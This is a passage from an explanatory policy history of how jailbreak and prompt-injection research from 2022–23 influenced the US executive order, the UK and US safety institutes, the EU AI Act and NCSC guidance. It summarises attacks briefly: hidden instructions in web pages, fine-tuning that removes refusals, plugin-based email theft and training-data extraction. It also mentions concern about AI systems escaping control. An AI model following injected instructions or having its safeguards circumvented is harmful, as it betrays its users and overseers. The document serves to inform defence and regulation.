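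The best sign that jailbreak research influenced the order is in its definitions. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could, for example, help a beginner make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its maker had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. An official who trusted safety training would have had reason to exempt such models. The clause is consistent with what Zou, Wei and others had shown that summer, and with the public knowledge that owners of open models can remove safeguards, but the text doesn't show which consideration led to it. The order's definition of red teaming included finding discriminatory output as well as security flaws, much like the mix of tasks at DEF CON. It is plausible that jailbreak research influenced the first definition and DEF CON the second.

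This research does not explain the order as a whole. The order also dealt with immigration, civil rights, competition, jobs and the government's own use of AI, none of which depends on whether a chatbot can be tricked.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days after the order, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. The declaration focuses on the most capable models and the risks of deliberate misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and of systems escaping their makers' control. It does not mention jailbreaks or prompt injection.

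The summit grew out of a different set of arguments. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In late May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and within a week had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak announced the summit in June. Those concerns have little to do with a chatbot that helps a user write a phishing email, but jailbreaks matter to them indirectly because safeguards are one of the things that prevent malicious users from misusing a dangerous model.

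At the summit Sunak launched the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up with £100 million in April 2023, before most of the academic work on jailbreaks. There is no evidence that the research of 2022 and 2023 led the government to create the institute.

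Research did influence the institute's later work. When it set out its approach to testing in early 2024, it listed four subjects: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. In May 2024 it reported that basic jailbreaks had worked on every model it tested. This was a change, because chatbot makers had kept most such results to themselves, while the institute was a public body with staff to attack models and a duty to report. The government created the institute because of extreme risks, but its staff also worked on the problem that jailbreak researchers had been studying.

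### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Two of the duties it imposes concern attacks, and they have very different histories.

Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, their makers must also guard against data poisoning and adversarial examples. Both terms come from machine-learning research older than ChatGPT, and the European Commission included them in its first proposal in April 2021, more than a year before Goodside's tweets. Lawmakers later added attacks on pretrained components and on confidentiality. Language models may have influenced those additions, but they did not prompt the duty itself.

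The other duty, in Article 55, applies to makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classifies as models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The maker must evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The 2021 proposal had no such duty because it classified products by their use, and ChatGPT has no single use.

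That gap was visible by March 2023, when Europol noted that some people wanted general-purpose systems like ChatGPT classed as high risk, but that nobody was sure how this could work in practice. Lawmakers spent much of the year on the question and reached a deal in December. By then, "adversarial testing" was a familiar term in company documents, research papers and the White House commitments, so the Act's drafters could have taken it from any of these. The Act's preamble, which explains its purposes, also lists the circumvention of safety measures among the risks that makers should consider. Jailbreak research is a plausible source for that phrase, but the preamble doesn't cite one.

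The link between research and regulation becomes explicit only in a later document, the code of practice that the Commission received in July 2025. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for signatories to have safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Qi and colleagues had shown in October 2023 that a customer could undo a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples.

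### Other explanations

ChatGPT's popularity is the strongest alternative to research as an explanation for why governments acted. Europol and David C both began by citing it. Nearly ten years of research on image classifiers had produced technical papers and draft standards, but agencies issued no comparable series of public warnings until a product with a very large number of users appeared. However, popularity can't explain what the warnings contained. BSI could not have described instructions hidden in a web page just from knowing that many people used ChatGPT.

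The two causes also reinforced each other. As the chatbot gained users, more people looked for ways to break it, and the press wrote about their screenshots.

In spring 2023 Italy's data regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT and, according to Silicon UK, opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI's data collection complied with European privacy law. The regulator was concerned about the legal basis for using people's data, the protection of children and a recent leak of users' conversations caused by an ordinary software fault. Nasr and colleagues did not show that ChatGPT would repeat its training data until November, so their research can't have prompted the ban. It did later give regulators proof that a model can retain personal details. Vassilev and colleagues mention the ban in their discussion of indirect prompt injection and privacy, which could suggest to readers that attackers had caused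 it.

| Response | Influence of the 2022–23 evidence on its content | Likeliest reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Europol's report, March 2023 | Documented for public jailbreaks; unsupported for academic papers | ChatGPT's popularity |
| BSI's warning, July 2023 | Documented | New demonstrations and the spread of plugins |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Plausible for public jailbreaks; ruled out for Zou and colleagues | ChatGPT's popularity and concern about extreme risks |
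| NCSC's posts, August 2023 | Documented | Businesses building on language models |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Plausible for its definitions | Many concerns, including extreme risks |
| Bletchley and the UK institute, November 2023 | Unsupported for their founding; plausible for the institute's later tests | Concern about extreme risks |
| UK–US guidelines, November 2023 | Plausible | Businesses building on language models |
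| NIST's taxonomy, January 2024 | Documented | A project older than ChatGPT |
| AI Act, robustness of high-risk systems | Unsupported | Proposed in 2021 |
| AI Act, testing of the largest models | Plausible | ChatGPT's popularity |

The documented cases of research influencing governments are all non-binding technical papers or warnings. This is partly because officials cite sources in the footnotes of warnings, while laws have no footnotes. Advisers may well have shown jailbreaks to ministers and negotiators in 2023 without leaving a public record. On the available evidence, research had its clearest effect on the officials who advise developers, and a weaker, harder-to-trace effect on those who make rules.

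### What remains in late 2026

The binding part of the American response ended on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report red-team results. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make such reports routine but never completed it. The US AI Safety Institute still exists, but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. NIST's taxonomy, the American measure with the best-documented basis in research, also survives because it is advisory and never depended on the order.

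The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The UK's guidance on prompt injection remains voluntary. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services and their suppliers, was still before Parliament in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026).

The main legal duty to test chatbots against attack that came out of this period is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. It has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can fine their makers from August 2026. The Act's duty on high-risk systems, which lawmakers proposed earlier, is not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. So the duty with a plausible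 link to chatbot research took effect first.

Article 55 requires a company to look for flaws and reduce the risk. It doesn't require the model to withstand every attack. Few companies could meet such a requirement, because the best attacks still succeed against most models. A company that tests thoroughly and finds a working jailbreak could still comply by adding monitoring and filters.

The NCSC has become more pessimistic about prompt injection. In 2023, David C wrote that it might be an inherent problem with the technology. In December 2025, he explained why in more detail in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Because a language model only predicts the next token, it has no built-in distinction between commands and data, and every proposed defence tries to add one. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully prevented in the way that SQL injection can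 be.

David C proposed a different comparison, the "confused deputy", an old term for a program with special powers that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Engineers can normally repair such a program, but he called language models "inherently confusable". He argued that developers should therefore assume the model will be tricked and use ordinary software to enforce firm limits on what it can do. He also passed on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from someone, its powers should drop to what that person would be allowed. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

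David C advised readers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He said that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and that security improved only after a decade of data theft. He thinks the same could happen with prompt injection as companies add language models to most of their software.

This post links to Willison's post of September 2022 and to Preamble's account of its report to OpenAI. It also thanks Johann Rehberger, who had stolen email through ChatGPT's plugins in 2023, for discussing the subject. The research on defences that it recommends comes from Google, Microsoft and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. People who had found these flaws in their spare time were now informing government advice directly, rather than through newspaper reports.

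Agencies have since turned to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf with less supervision. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK have written joint guidance on them. On its website, the Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to consider simpler alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. The NCSC has also issued interim advice on human oversight, isolating agents, access controls and ways to stop agents quickly. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that this advice followed several recent incidents. In 2023, the evidence available to the agencies had come mostly from demonstrations.
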